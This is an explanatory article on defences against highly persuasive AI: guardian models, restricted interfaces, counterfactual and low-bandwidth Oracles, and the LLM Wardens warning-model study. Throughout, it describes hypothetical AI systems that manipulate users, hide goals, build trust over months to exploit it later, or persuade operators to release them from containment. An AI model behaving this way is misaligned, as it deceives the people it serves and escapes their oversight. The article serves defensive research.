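# Guardian AIs and Restricted Interfaces as Protection Against Extreme AI Persuasion

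## What extreme persuasion means and what a guardian could do

Guardian AIs and restricted interfaces are two proposed defences against AI systems that are unusually good at changing people's minds. A guardian is an AI system that protects a person, called its principal, by standing between them and possible persuaders. Spam filters already stand between senders and readers in this way, though against much weaker opponents. A restricted interface is a channel that limits the form, length or content of what an AI can communicate. For example, an AI that can only answer yes or no has little room to flatter or frighten anyone.

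A persuader here is any AI system that tries to change what a person believes or does, whether for its own ends or for whoever runs it. Both defences are meant to protect against extreme persuasion, a hypothetical ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more reliably than the best human persuaders can. Nobody has observed this ability. In paid experiments, current chatbots have produced moderate shifts in opinion, larger than those skilled humans produced, but how much further they could go is disputed.

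### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion is different because it uses threats and other incentives that a person cannot refuse. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a friend without lying, by playing on her guilt.

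The same paper distinguishes between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation harms a person whatever the outcome, because it bypasses or undermines her judgement. Rational persuasion does no such harm, but it can still have a harmful outcome. For example, an AI that convinces its users to count calories may help one of them and endanger another who is already underweight. A guardian that judged messages by their outcomes would have to predict how they would affect people's lives. Judging the process looks easier, and it suggests the simple rule of blocking manipulation while allowing rational arguments.

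The rule matters because a guardian that stopped everything persuasive would cut its principal off from a doctor's good advice, and one that stopped only falsehoods would let through a stream of true but carefully selected horror stories. Unfortunately, arguments and tricks tend to come together. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who both cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body. They also hold that an argument in technical language the listener cannot follow is manipulation posing as reason. If that is right, the same paragraph can be rational persuasion for an engineer and manipulation for a layperson, and a guardian that doesn't know the reader will sometimes misjudge it. To know the reader well enough, the guardian must hold a good deal of private information about her,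 which gives others more reason to capture it, that is, to make it serve someone other than its principal.

### How persuasive AI systems are now

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The models were told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

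The researchers also instructed some models to tell stories, some to appeal to the participant's moral values, and others to supply facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were only told to be as persuasive as possible. They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density, and estimated that it explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions.

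Personalisation had a much smaller effect. In some conditions the researchers gave models the participant's initial attitude and reasons, and in others they trained models on such data together with age, gender and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. A guardian that hid users' personal data from persuaders would therefore have removed almost none of the effect in these short conversations between strangers.

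Smaller developers can build persuasive models too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would shift opinion most, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. This raised the opinion shift produced by an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards that leading companies build into their own products don't affect such a model, but protection on the user's side could, in principle, work against any persuader.

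Four later experiments tested whether such systems are more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

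Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's normal replies were 294 words long and took less than a second. When the researchers held it to roughly 50 words and a minute and a half per reply, as with the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

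The last of the four experiments measured donations. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised giving by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6%. The sums were small, but donating is an action, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated.

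Most of this wore off. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

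It isn't clear whether this kind of influence is rational persuasion or manipulation. Presenting many factual claims looks like rational persuasion, but participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied. The researchers offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may be persuasive in itself, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A persuader that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which meets the definition of manipulation.

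Fact-checking by a guardian would therefore help less than one might hope. In the most persuasive set-ups of the 2025 experiments, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. A perfect fact-checker would still let through about 15 accurate claims, more than three times as many as in an average conversation. It would protect people from false beliefs, but if the number of claims is what persuades them, much of the persuasive effect would remain.

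### Persuasion in a study and influence in the world

Felix Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts these results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, but doubts that the effects will be as strong in the real world. He calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change the mind of someone who already has an opinion. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is far from evidence of mind control.

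An earlier essay by Simon, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, points out that researchers paid participants to talk with a chatbot, while people outside a study have other things to do. People are also sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount information from sources they dislike. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the experiments, says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it is unclear whether people would choose to have the long, fact-heavy discussions in which persuasion worked best. Some may avoid them on principle. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the US and the UK on how people react to the prospect of such outreach, warns that exposure to automated persuasion may be significantly limited if people view it negatively. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint,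 expects that most people will continue to read little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult.

This argument is strong for elections, and the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured supports it. It is weaker for other persuaders. A campaign has to find voters and hold their attention for a quarter of an hour, but an assistant that someone uses every morning for help with work, money or a quarrel at home already has that person's attention and probably some of their trust. Guardians would matter most in cases like this, where Simon's bottlenecks are already gone.

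### Two forms that extreme persuasion might take

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI. That is a lot for a single conversation, but more than half were still unconvinced, even though changing their minds had no consequences for them. A system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that, according to influential theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded.

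An AI could get around such limits with patience. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a longtime adviser because the AI has produced evidence of betrayal. According to the essay, the AI probably could not convince anyone that 1+1=3, and probably would not need to. A commenter on the essay adds that the AI might not have to be a great talker, because it would earn trust by visibly succeeding at useful work and would come to control much of the information people use to make decisions.

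A guardian that checked messages one at a time would find nothing wrong here, only months of good advice followed by a warning about a colleague, with documents attached. To catch the betrayal story, it would need a long memory and an independent way to check the documents. None of the experiments described above directly tested this form of persuasion, since each measured the effect of brief conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

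The other possible form needs neither trust nor much time. It would be an input, perhaps a sentence, a sound or an image, that changes a belief or triggers an act without passing through conscious judgement, much as an optical illusion still fools a viewer who knows how it works. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. A few deliberate changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. No one knows whether human minds have comparable weak points for belief and action. The familiar tricks that work beneath notice are mild, such as a pre-ticked option or a high first price that makes the second look fair. If strong ones exist, a warning next to the message would come too late, because reading the message does the damage, so protection would have to work before the message reached the person.

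### What an intermediary can do

Suppose Ruth's boiler breaks down in January. The repair company's website has a chatbot that sympathises, quotes figures on how often old boilers fail, and tells her that the price of a ten-year cover plan goes up at midnight. Ruth has a guardian on her phone that could do four things for her.

A guardian could warn Ruth with a note beside the chat, saying that the assistant works for the company that sells the plan and that the published terms mention no deadline. She would still read every word the chatbot writes and decide for herself. Some evidence suggests that warnings help, at least in politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with a total of 3,208 participants, that compared a general warning about AI persuasion with no warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI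 Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. It used 60 policy positions drawn from those on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. The content of the notice seems to matter, since Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which merely labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference. These notices are fixed, but a guardian could also comment on the conversation as it unfolds, which researchers have begun to test.

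The guardian could also filter the conversation by holding back the message about midnight or closing the chat. This protects Ruth even when she is tired and would ignore a warning. It also exposes her to false alarms, where the guardian warns about or blocks a harmless exchange. If the price really does rise at midnight, she pays more and may never find out why. Filtering also depends on recognising manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues describe classifiers that work from few or no examples as a weak defence against a determined opponent. They report better results for models trained on larger sets of labelled cases.

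The guardian could also rewrite the chatbot's message, so that Ruth receives only two lines saying that the policy provides ten years of cover at £22 a month and costs £150 to cancel. This removes the sympathy and the urgency, but also the tone, which might have helped her judge the seller for herself. The guardian now chooses every word she reads. A restricted interface would have a similar effect without relying on a second AI's judgement, for example by letting the chatbot fill in only a price, a duration and a cancellation fee.

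Finally, the guardian could act for her. Ruth tells it that she wants heating by Friday and will not spend more than £300. It deals with the chatbot, declines the plan and books a repair. The chatbot never reaches Ruth, so even an input that bypassed conscious judgement could not affect her directly. But the chatbot can now target the guardian, which may have weak points of its own. The guardian also has to predict what Ruth would want if the company offers something she did not foresee, and she may not notice a mistake until the bill comes.

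### Surroundings that persuaders have already changed

This all assumes Ruth is talking directly with the persuader. Suppose instead that she asks her brother, who bought the same plan last week after a long chat with the same bot and now recommends it warmly. She then looks in a local online group, where several neighbours agree with him and AI wrote a few of the posts. Her guardian sees an honest message from a relative and a discussion among people she knows.

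None of the four powers fits this case well. The guardian could warn Ruth about her brother's opinion, but he is sincere and most of what he says may be true. Filtering him out would harm her more than a bad contract would. To help, the guardian would have to either find out where his opinion came from, which means following other people's conversations, or bring in information that her circle lacks. Ruth could weigh every reason she hears with perfect care and still choose badly, because other people have already decided what she hears.

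## Limiting what the AI can say to a person

A restricted interface has the same blind spot, because it covers one channel and Ruth's brother uses another. But it doesn't have to detect manipulation on the channel it covers, because it applies the same limits to every message, whether a sales trick or sound advice.

Much of the theory comes from AI safety research on a different danger, that an AI might talk its operators into releasing it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, and points out that even a perfectly sealed Oracle affects the world through its answers and might use them to get out. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one answer available that would bring this about. If it could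 choose freely, it would give that answer. The same reasoning applies if the reward comes from selling Ruth a cover plan.

### A fixed list of answers

In the low-bandwidth design, the Oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. If no answer on the list can lead to its release, its choice doesn't matter for safety. The smallest such list has two answers, yes and no.

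The list and the reward together define the question. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the AI chooses from a list of companies, and its reward depends on how well the chosen company's shares do over the next week. Choosing the best performer earns 1, choosing the worst earns 0, and the rewards for the others are evenly spaced in between, so choosing the third best of 16 earns 13/15, or about 0.87.

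Some questions, such as which of several research projects deserves money, have no answer that anyone can look up afterwards. If the users fund only the project the Oracle picks, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, drawn at random, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The users' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. Armstrong's 2019 forum post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an Oracle, applied the idea to a choice among a million projects.

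People read these answers before the outcome is known, so an answer can help cause the outcome it predicts. If the Oracle names a share, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle gives one. Ruth could safely ask which of 16 spare parts fits her boiler. If she asked which of 16 hobbies she would enjoy most next year, she would probably take up the one the Oracle named and enjoy it more than the 15 she never tried. The Oracle would then get full marks for a prediction that came true because it influenced her choice.

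### How much a short answer can carry

Bandwidth here means the number of bits an answer can carry, where one bit is a choice between two options. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 16 carries at most 4. Free text can carry far more. Each word from a vocabulary of 20,000 can carry up to 14.3 bits, so 20 words can carry up to about 286. Real sentences carry less, because grammar and meaning rule out most sequences of words.

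| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 answers | 16 | 4 |
| A form with 64 prices, 16 durations and 32 cancellation fees | 32,768 | 15 |
| One project out of a million | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| 20 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 | about 10⁸⁶ | about 286 |

Restricting an answer to a few bits limits how much the AI can increase the risk of a mistake. Suppose an answer drawn at random from the list of 16 would lead Ruth into a serious mistake once in 10,000 times. The 16 risks then average 1 in 10,000 and add up to 16 in 10,000, and no single answer can be riskier than that total. An AI that always picked the worst answer could therefore multiply her risk by at most 16. With *k* bits, the maximum multiplier is 2 to the power *k*. For 20 freely chosen words, the maximum has 87 digits, so it doesn't limit her risk.

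Limiting what the AI can say does not make its answers true. If Ruth has picked some mushrooms and asks whether they are safe to eat, a wrong yes could kill her, even though it is only one bit. The multiplier gives no reassurance here, because a random answer would already be wrong half the time.

Bits also don't measure how forcefully the answers are worded. If the repair company wrote the list, all 16 answers could be sales pitches, and a choice among them would still carry 4 bits. So the list has to come from Ruth's side, and whoever writes it for her decides what she can hear. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest instead drawing up a list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing anything shorter, but nobody knows that length for a human reader.

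The protection weakens with each question. Two questions with 16 possible answers each allow 256 combinations, and four allow 65,536. With four questions the multiplier is larger than 10,000, so Ruth loses the guarantee she had for a single question. Four short answers may still be far too few to manipulate anyone, but the arithmetic alone no longer rules it out. After 72 questions the AI has sent 288 bits, slightly more than 20 free words could carry.

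Armstrong and O'Rourke require the Oracle's reward to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the next answer. Otherwise the Oracle could earn reward through a series of answers that are each harmless but do damage together. The same problem can arise with two Oracles. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could get 5 bits from each of two Oracles. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the full answer, both Oracles may have an incentive to make it harmful.

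Even a strict limit does little against a patient persuader. If an AI answers one yes-or-no question a day and is right for eleven months, Ruth will have good reason to trust it in the twelfth, when it can exploit that trust with a single wrong answer.

### Answers rewarded only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, lets the AI say anything but changes what it gains by saying it. Suppose Ruth wants to know what her February gas bill will be.

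1. Ruth asks, and the AI produces a number that she can't yet see.
2. A random draw decides what happens to the number. On rare occasions, say one in 100, the system hides it from everyone for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic judge waits for the real bill, compares it with the hidden number and rewards the AI for accuracy.
4. On the other 99 occasions, the system shuts the AI down with a reward of zero, and only then shows Ruth the number.

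Suppose the AI's honest estimate is £150, but it could say £400 to frighten Ruth into buying something. In 99 cases out of 100, she reads the answer and the AI earns zero, however frightened she is. In the other case, the answer is erased before she sees it, so it can't frighten her, and the judge deducts the square of the error from the AI's score. If the bill comes to £160, the AI loses 100 points for answering £150 and 57,600 for answering £400.

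In general, the reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the AI's answer, *F* is the true value, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the AI gets the best expected score by giving the expected value of *F*. Squared error is an example. Its expected size is the variance of *F*, which the AI can't change, plus the square of the gap between the answer and the expected value, so it is smallest when the gap is zero. Since only erasures count, the relevant expected value is the one for cases where nobody reads the answer. In those cases *F* doesn't depend on the answer, so the AI can improve its expected score only by being more accurate.

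This argument needs several assumptions. The reward must again be episodic, or the AI could gain reward later from what Ruth did after reading the answer. The answer must not affect the random draw. The judge must be impossible to manipulate, because its reaction is the only one that still affects the reward. And after an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second Oracle the same question. Otherwise the first Oracle would be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and that answer could change that world.

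Training also has to produce a system that actually chooses its answers to earn this reward, which is much harder to guarantee. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, counterfactual Oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the degree that their design makes them ignore the consequences of their predictions. Ideally they would ignore those consequences completely, but the post describes this as unlikely to arise by default and gives no way to train for it.

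Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the public prediction was 6, it made 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

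The second result is intended. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy on its public predictions would do best by predicting 10.5 for the same company, and the profit would then be exactly 10.5 (4.2 from the company itself and 6.3 from the prediction). The prediction would be perfectly accurate because publishing it had raised the profit. The counterfactual Oracle still predicts 6, which is wrong when the prediction is published. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows how the scoring works but gives no evidence that the design would work against a capable persuader.

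The design takes a lot of work to use. Ruth goes without an answer once in 100 times, and the AI learns only from those occasions, so it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them. After each erasure, someone also has to find out the correct answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must give the treatment in the cases where the answer was hidden. And as Armstrong admits in *Contest*, users of either design can't hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean, and a counterfactual Oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody has read it, rather than the one its users live in.

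In return, the answers can be long, since one erasure can cover many questions. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking the Oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum in some future period. Another participant asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers. If the Oracle predicted those posts accurately, its answer would be manipulative too, even though the Oracle had no motive to manipulate anyone.

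A more basic difficulty is that someone in Ruth's position can't change what the company rewards its chatbot for, even though she can put a form between herself and the chatbot. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion, similarly suggests that the counterfactual design may help only with purpose-built, sealed question-answering systems. A developer could adopt the design, or a regulator could require it, but a guardian can't impose it on a persuader from outside.

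### Looser limits on ordinary conversation

Most people want more from an AI than a forecast or a choice from a list. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists less restrictive measures against AI systems that are mildly superhuman at persuasion. The post is mainly about developers' staff who work with newly trained models, but some of its measures limit what reaches a person and could protect anyone.

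The post makes three assumptions. The first is that neither people nor software can easily detect persuasion or manipulation, which is a reason to prefer limiting the channel over relying on a guardian's warnings. The second is that the influence doesn't spread, so a person whom the AI has persuaded doesn't gain its power to persuade others. The third is that persuasion is gradual, so no ten words can make someone do something terrible. This excludes inputs that bypass conscious judgement, although some of the measures would be most useful against them.

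**Paraphrasing** means having a weaker model rewrite the stronger model's answers, so that the person reads only the new version. This removes influence that depends on exact wording, such as a flattering tone or a phrase that sways readers without their noticing, but it leaves the content. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) expect paraphrasing to curb persuasion by style, but not rational persuasion, deception or the offer of a reward. Suppose the chatbot truthfully tells Ruth that three boilers in her street failed last winter, but leaves out the 60 that didn't. A faithful paraphrase would still mention only the three that failed. Packing in facts worked best in the experiments on political persuasion, so much of the effect might survive paraphrasing.

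Having a weaker model paraphrase the stronger model's answers makes them less accurate and less warm. The weaker model may garble explanations it can't follow, which are the ones people consult the stronger model for. The post suggests that paraphrasing might be needed only at first, or when there are warning signs of manipulation. But it also assumes that manipulation is hard to detect, and if so, waiting for warning signs wouldn't be enough and the paraphrasing would have to be constant.

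The weaker model could also rewrite what the person types, so that the AI learns less about her from her spelling, dialect or mood. The AI would then be less able to tailor its messages to her, though it would still see everything she states outright. Such tailoring has added little to persuasion in experiments so far. Rewriting would also hide things that a good adviser should notice, such as panic in a message about chest pain. The post adds that developers should not train the AI on users' feedback from rewritten conversations, because this could teach it what still wins approval after the rewriting.

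In early testing, people would communicate with the AI only through text. Images would be added next, then audio, then video, and finally video with sound. Starting with text prevents the AI from influencing people with a warm voice, a trustworthy face, or any image or sound that might affect them directly. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself. Its author mostly agrees about ten common words but is much less confident about five seconds of unrestricted audio, which is about as long as it takes to say them.

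The difference in bandwidth supports this. Ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000 carry at most 143 bits, while five seconds of ordinary telephone sound take up 320,000 bits. Most of those bits make no difference a listener would notice, but they leave far more room for an unusual input, if one exists. The rule does not reduce the persuasion researchers have measured in political conversations, because those conversations were already in text. It also excludes people who can't read a screen, and it would prevent Ruth from watching a video on how to restart her boiler.

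**Time limits.** The post suggests no more than about one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. This should reduce fatigue and give people more chance to think or ask someone else than they have in a fast exchange. But ten turns would take 40 minutes, so even the longest of the political conversations described earlier would fit within one session. Someone awake for 16 hours could still exchange 120 messages a day, which is plenty for an AI that builds trust over months. The limits would also delay help for anyone in a hurry, such as Ruth, who has no heating in January.

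A time limit works better when combined with a length limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. They imposed both limits together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of slower replies from that of shorter ones. But the AI also made fewer factual claims under these limits, which suggests that length mattered.

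Their method also shows that asking an AI to be brief isn't enough. Software could enforce the delays, but when the researchers told the models to write about 51 words, some kept writing more and others kept writing less. So the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its final average to the right length. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its next target would be 41. The experiment only needed the right average, which still allows some long messages. An interface meant to protect someone would have to enforce the limit on every message, for instance by refusing to deliver anything longer than 50 words.

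**Proofs, code and scientific text.** Finally, the AI might be limited to certain kinds of output. The post suggests enforcing this with a grammar, a set of rules that stops the AI from writing any word or symbol that doesn't fit the format. This is a strong protection for formal proofs because they leave no room for flattery or threats. Unlike with a short list of answers, a separate program can also check every step, so the person doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning. But the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so someone still has to judge whether the premises describe the real world.

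The other two formats offer weaker protection because code usually contains comments in ordinary language and scientific text is written in it. A scientific summary without emotional appeals may still persuade through its choice of facts. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that even Oracles limited to a narrow subject can pose risks, because a larger AI system might exploit their flaws to manipulate the user. The stricter formats also exclude most of what people ask about, such as whether Ruth should replace her boiler.

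### A test with a model in place of the person

None of these measures is easy to test against extreme persuasion, because no extreme persuader exists. The post proposes a substitute test in which a fixed, weaker language model stands in for the human. Researchers would use reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a stronger model to steer conversations with the weaker one towards a set outcome as quickly or reliably as possible. They could then add a paraphraser or a length limit and measure how often the stronger model still succeeded.

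The post's author thinks the stronger model in this test would probably find odd inputs that work only because of quirks in the weaker one. A defence that stopped those inputs might do nothing against persuasion in a normal long conversation. A paraphraser, for instance, could do very well in the test just by scrambling odd strings of words. The author still considers this the least bad test available.

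No published study appears to have run the whole test. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) ran part of it, using reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a fixed model with 8 billion. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to two models from other developers that were not used in training. That is mildly encouraging for the proposed test, since tricks that exploited one model's quirks should not have carried over so well. But the persuader was the smaller model and remained less persuasive than leading models, and the experiment included no defence. *LLM Wardens* (2026) includes a defence in its simulated conversations, but that defence is a second model that advises the user, and it does not limit what the persuader may write.

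## A warning model tested in conversations with a persuasive AI

Lennart Wachowiak, Scott Blain and colleagues call that second model a warden. It can only warn, which is the mildest of the four things a guardian could do for Ruth. The researchers tested it with 120 people and in thousands of simulated conversations, and published the results in a May 2026 preprint, *LLM Wardens*.

Each conversation has a target, who has a decision to make, and an adversary, a language model with a hidden goal such as steering the target into a particular investment fund. The warden is another language model that follows the conversation. Every turn has the same three steps:

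1. The adversary sends the target a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the target a private note or stays silent.
3. The target replies to the adversary.

After the last turn, the target decides. The warden can't block or change anything the adversary writes, never communicates with it, and can't see its private reasoning.

The warden is an ordinary commercial model with no special training and about a page of instructions. Its instructions are to step in when it sees clear manipulation tactics (false urgency, guilt, a false claim to authority), suspicious claims, growing pressure after the target has resisted, or attempts to bypass established procedures. It should stay silent if the request looks routine or its concerns are only speculative. Each note gives a risk level, medium or high, followed by two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion. For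 Ruth, that might be to ask for the offer in writing.

A warden that objected to everything would stop every adversary, so the researchers also needed to measure false alarms. In some conversations they replaced the adversary with a benign agent, which had no hidden goal and honestly helped the target with the same decision.

### The experiment with people

The 120 participants were aged 18 to 68 and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Some had a warden and the rest did not. Everyone made four decisions in random order, two with an adversary and two with a benign agent, in conversations of 9 to 11 turns. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable comparison afterwards. They registered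 the question about false alarms as exploratory.

In the hiring task, participants compared two candidates with the help of an AI consultant, and the adversary argued for the weaker one. In the file task, a coding assistant asked for permissions while setting up a website, and the adversary tried to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home directory. In the board task, participants chose between a bold and a safe business plan, and the adversary pushed the bold one, although the data suggested it might pay less. In the investment task, a broker helped participants choose one of three simulated funds, and the adversary steered them towards a worse fund that earned the broker a high fee.

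Without a warden, the adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With a warden, this fell to 30.4%.

| Task | Fall in the adversary's success | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points | Fewer people chose the best fund |
| File access | 39 points | Fewer people granted access, but most offered a narrower alternative |
| Board pitch | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
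| Hiring | 19 points (not significant) | Fewer people chose the stronger candidate |

The 65.4% figure is higher than the share of people whose choice the adversary changed, because some would have chosen the weaker candidate or the worse fund anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden, since both groups faced the same adversary.

The hiring result could be due to chance. The study had 240 adversarial conversations, about 30 per task with a warden and 30 without, and a 19-point difference is not unusual in groups that small. But a warden might also do worse at hiring because no calculation settles which of two people to hire, so it can offer little beyond suspicion. In the other tasks, it could give better reasons. In one investment conversation, the warden advised the participant to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value" (the average return,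 weighted by probability), because these gave the best result. In one of the file conversations, it explained that a website project doesn't need access to all of someone's personal files. Both notes warned about the other party and also gave a sound reason for the right answer. Many important decisions outside a study are more like hiring than like choosing between funds with known odds.

The human study compared the warden only with no help, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from exposing manipulation. A second adviser that worked out which fund was best without mentioning manipulation might also have helped, as might a fixed reminder that the AI could have its own agenda. Wachowiak and colleagues leave open whether people responded to the advice, the alarm or just the warden's presence.

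Each participant had two adversarial conversations, and in one of them the adversary also received the participant's personality questionnaire scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any task. The estimated effect on success ranged from a decrease of 18.8 points in the hiring task to an increase of 20.1 points in the board task, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The political experiments described earlier are better evidence because they were much larger, and they found that personalisation added very little.

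### What the false alarms cost

With a benign agent, participants were 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision if they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In one conversation, it objected that the assistant had raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant said they preferred him, though a good colleague might raise doubts at that point too. In the investment task, some participants already wanted to avoid the worst possible outcome. The warden encouraged this and described the honest broker's interest in the highest average return as possible manipulation.

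Some of the loss was harmless. When the assistant in the file task asked to read the website folder to find a picture and a short biography, the warden flagged the request as too broad. Participants typically responded by uploading the files themselves or pasting in the text. This counts as a failure of the benign agent in the study, but work on the website could still go ahead, and the assistant saw less of the participant's computer.

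A warden's value depends on how often its user meets an adversary. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 conversations like those in the study, and 50 of them are adversarial. The warden prevents a bad decision in 35.0% of those 50, or about 18. It also causes a wrong decision in 8.6% of the other 950, or about 82. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Ruth is better off without the warden. With 200 adversarial conversations, it prevents 70 mistakes and causes 69, so she roughly breaks even.

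In general, let *p* be the share of conversations that are adversarial, and let *c* be the cost of giving in to manipulation, divided by the cost of wrongly rejecting honest advice. The warden helps on balance if 35.0 × *c* × *p* is greater than 8.6 × (1 − *p*), which is the same as

*p* > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0 × *c*).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If manipulation is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. The 2.4% figure is more realistic for someone who might lose her savings to a fraudster, and the 20% figure for someone choosing between two similar phone contracts. The harmless caution in the file task also lowers the threshold. If half of the 8.6 points were harmless, the threshold would be about 11% for equally harmful mistakes.

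These thresholds are less precise than they look. Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance test or confidence interval for the loss with benign agents. There were about 120 benign conversations with a warden and 120 without, which implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The true loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. At the high end, the threshold would be about 35% if both kinds of failure are equally bad.

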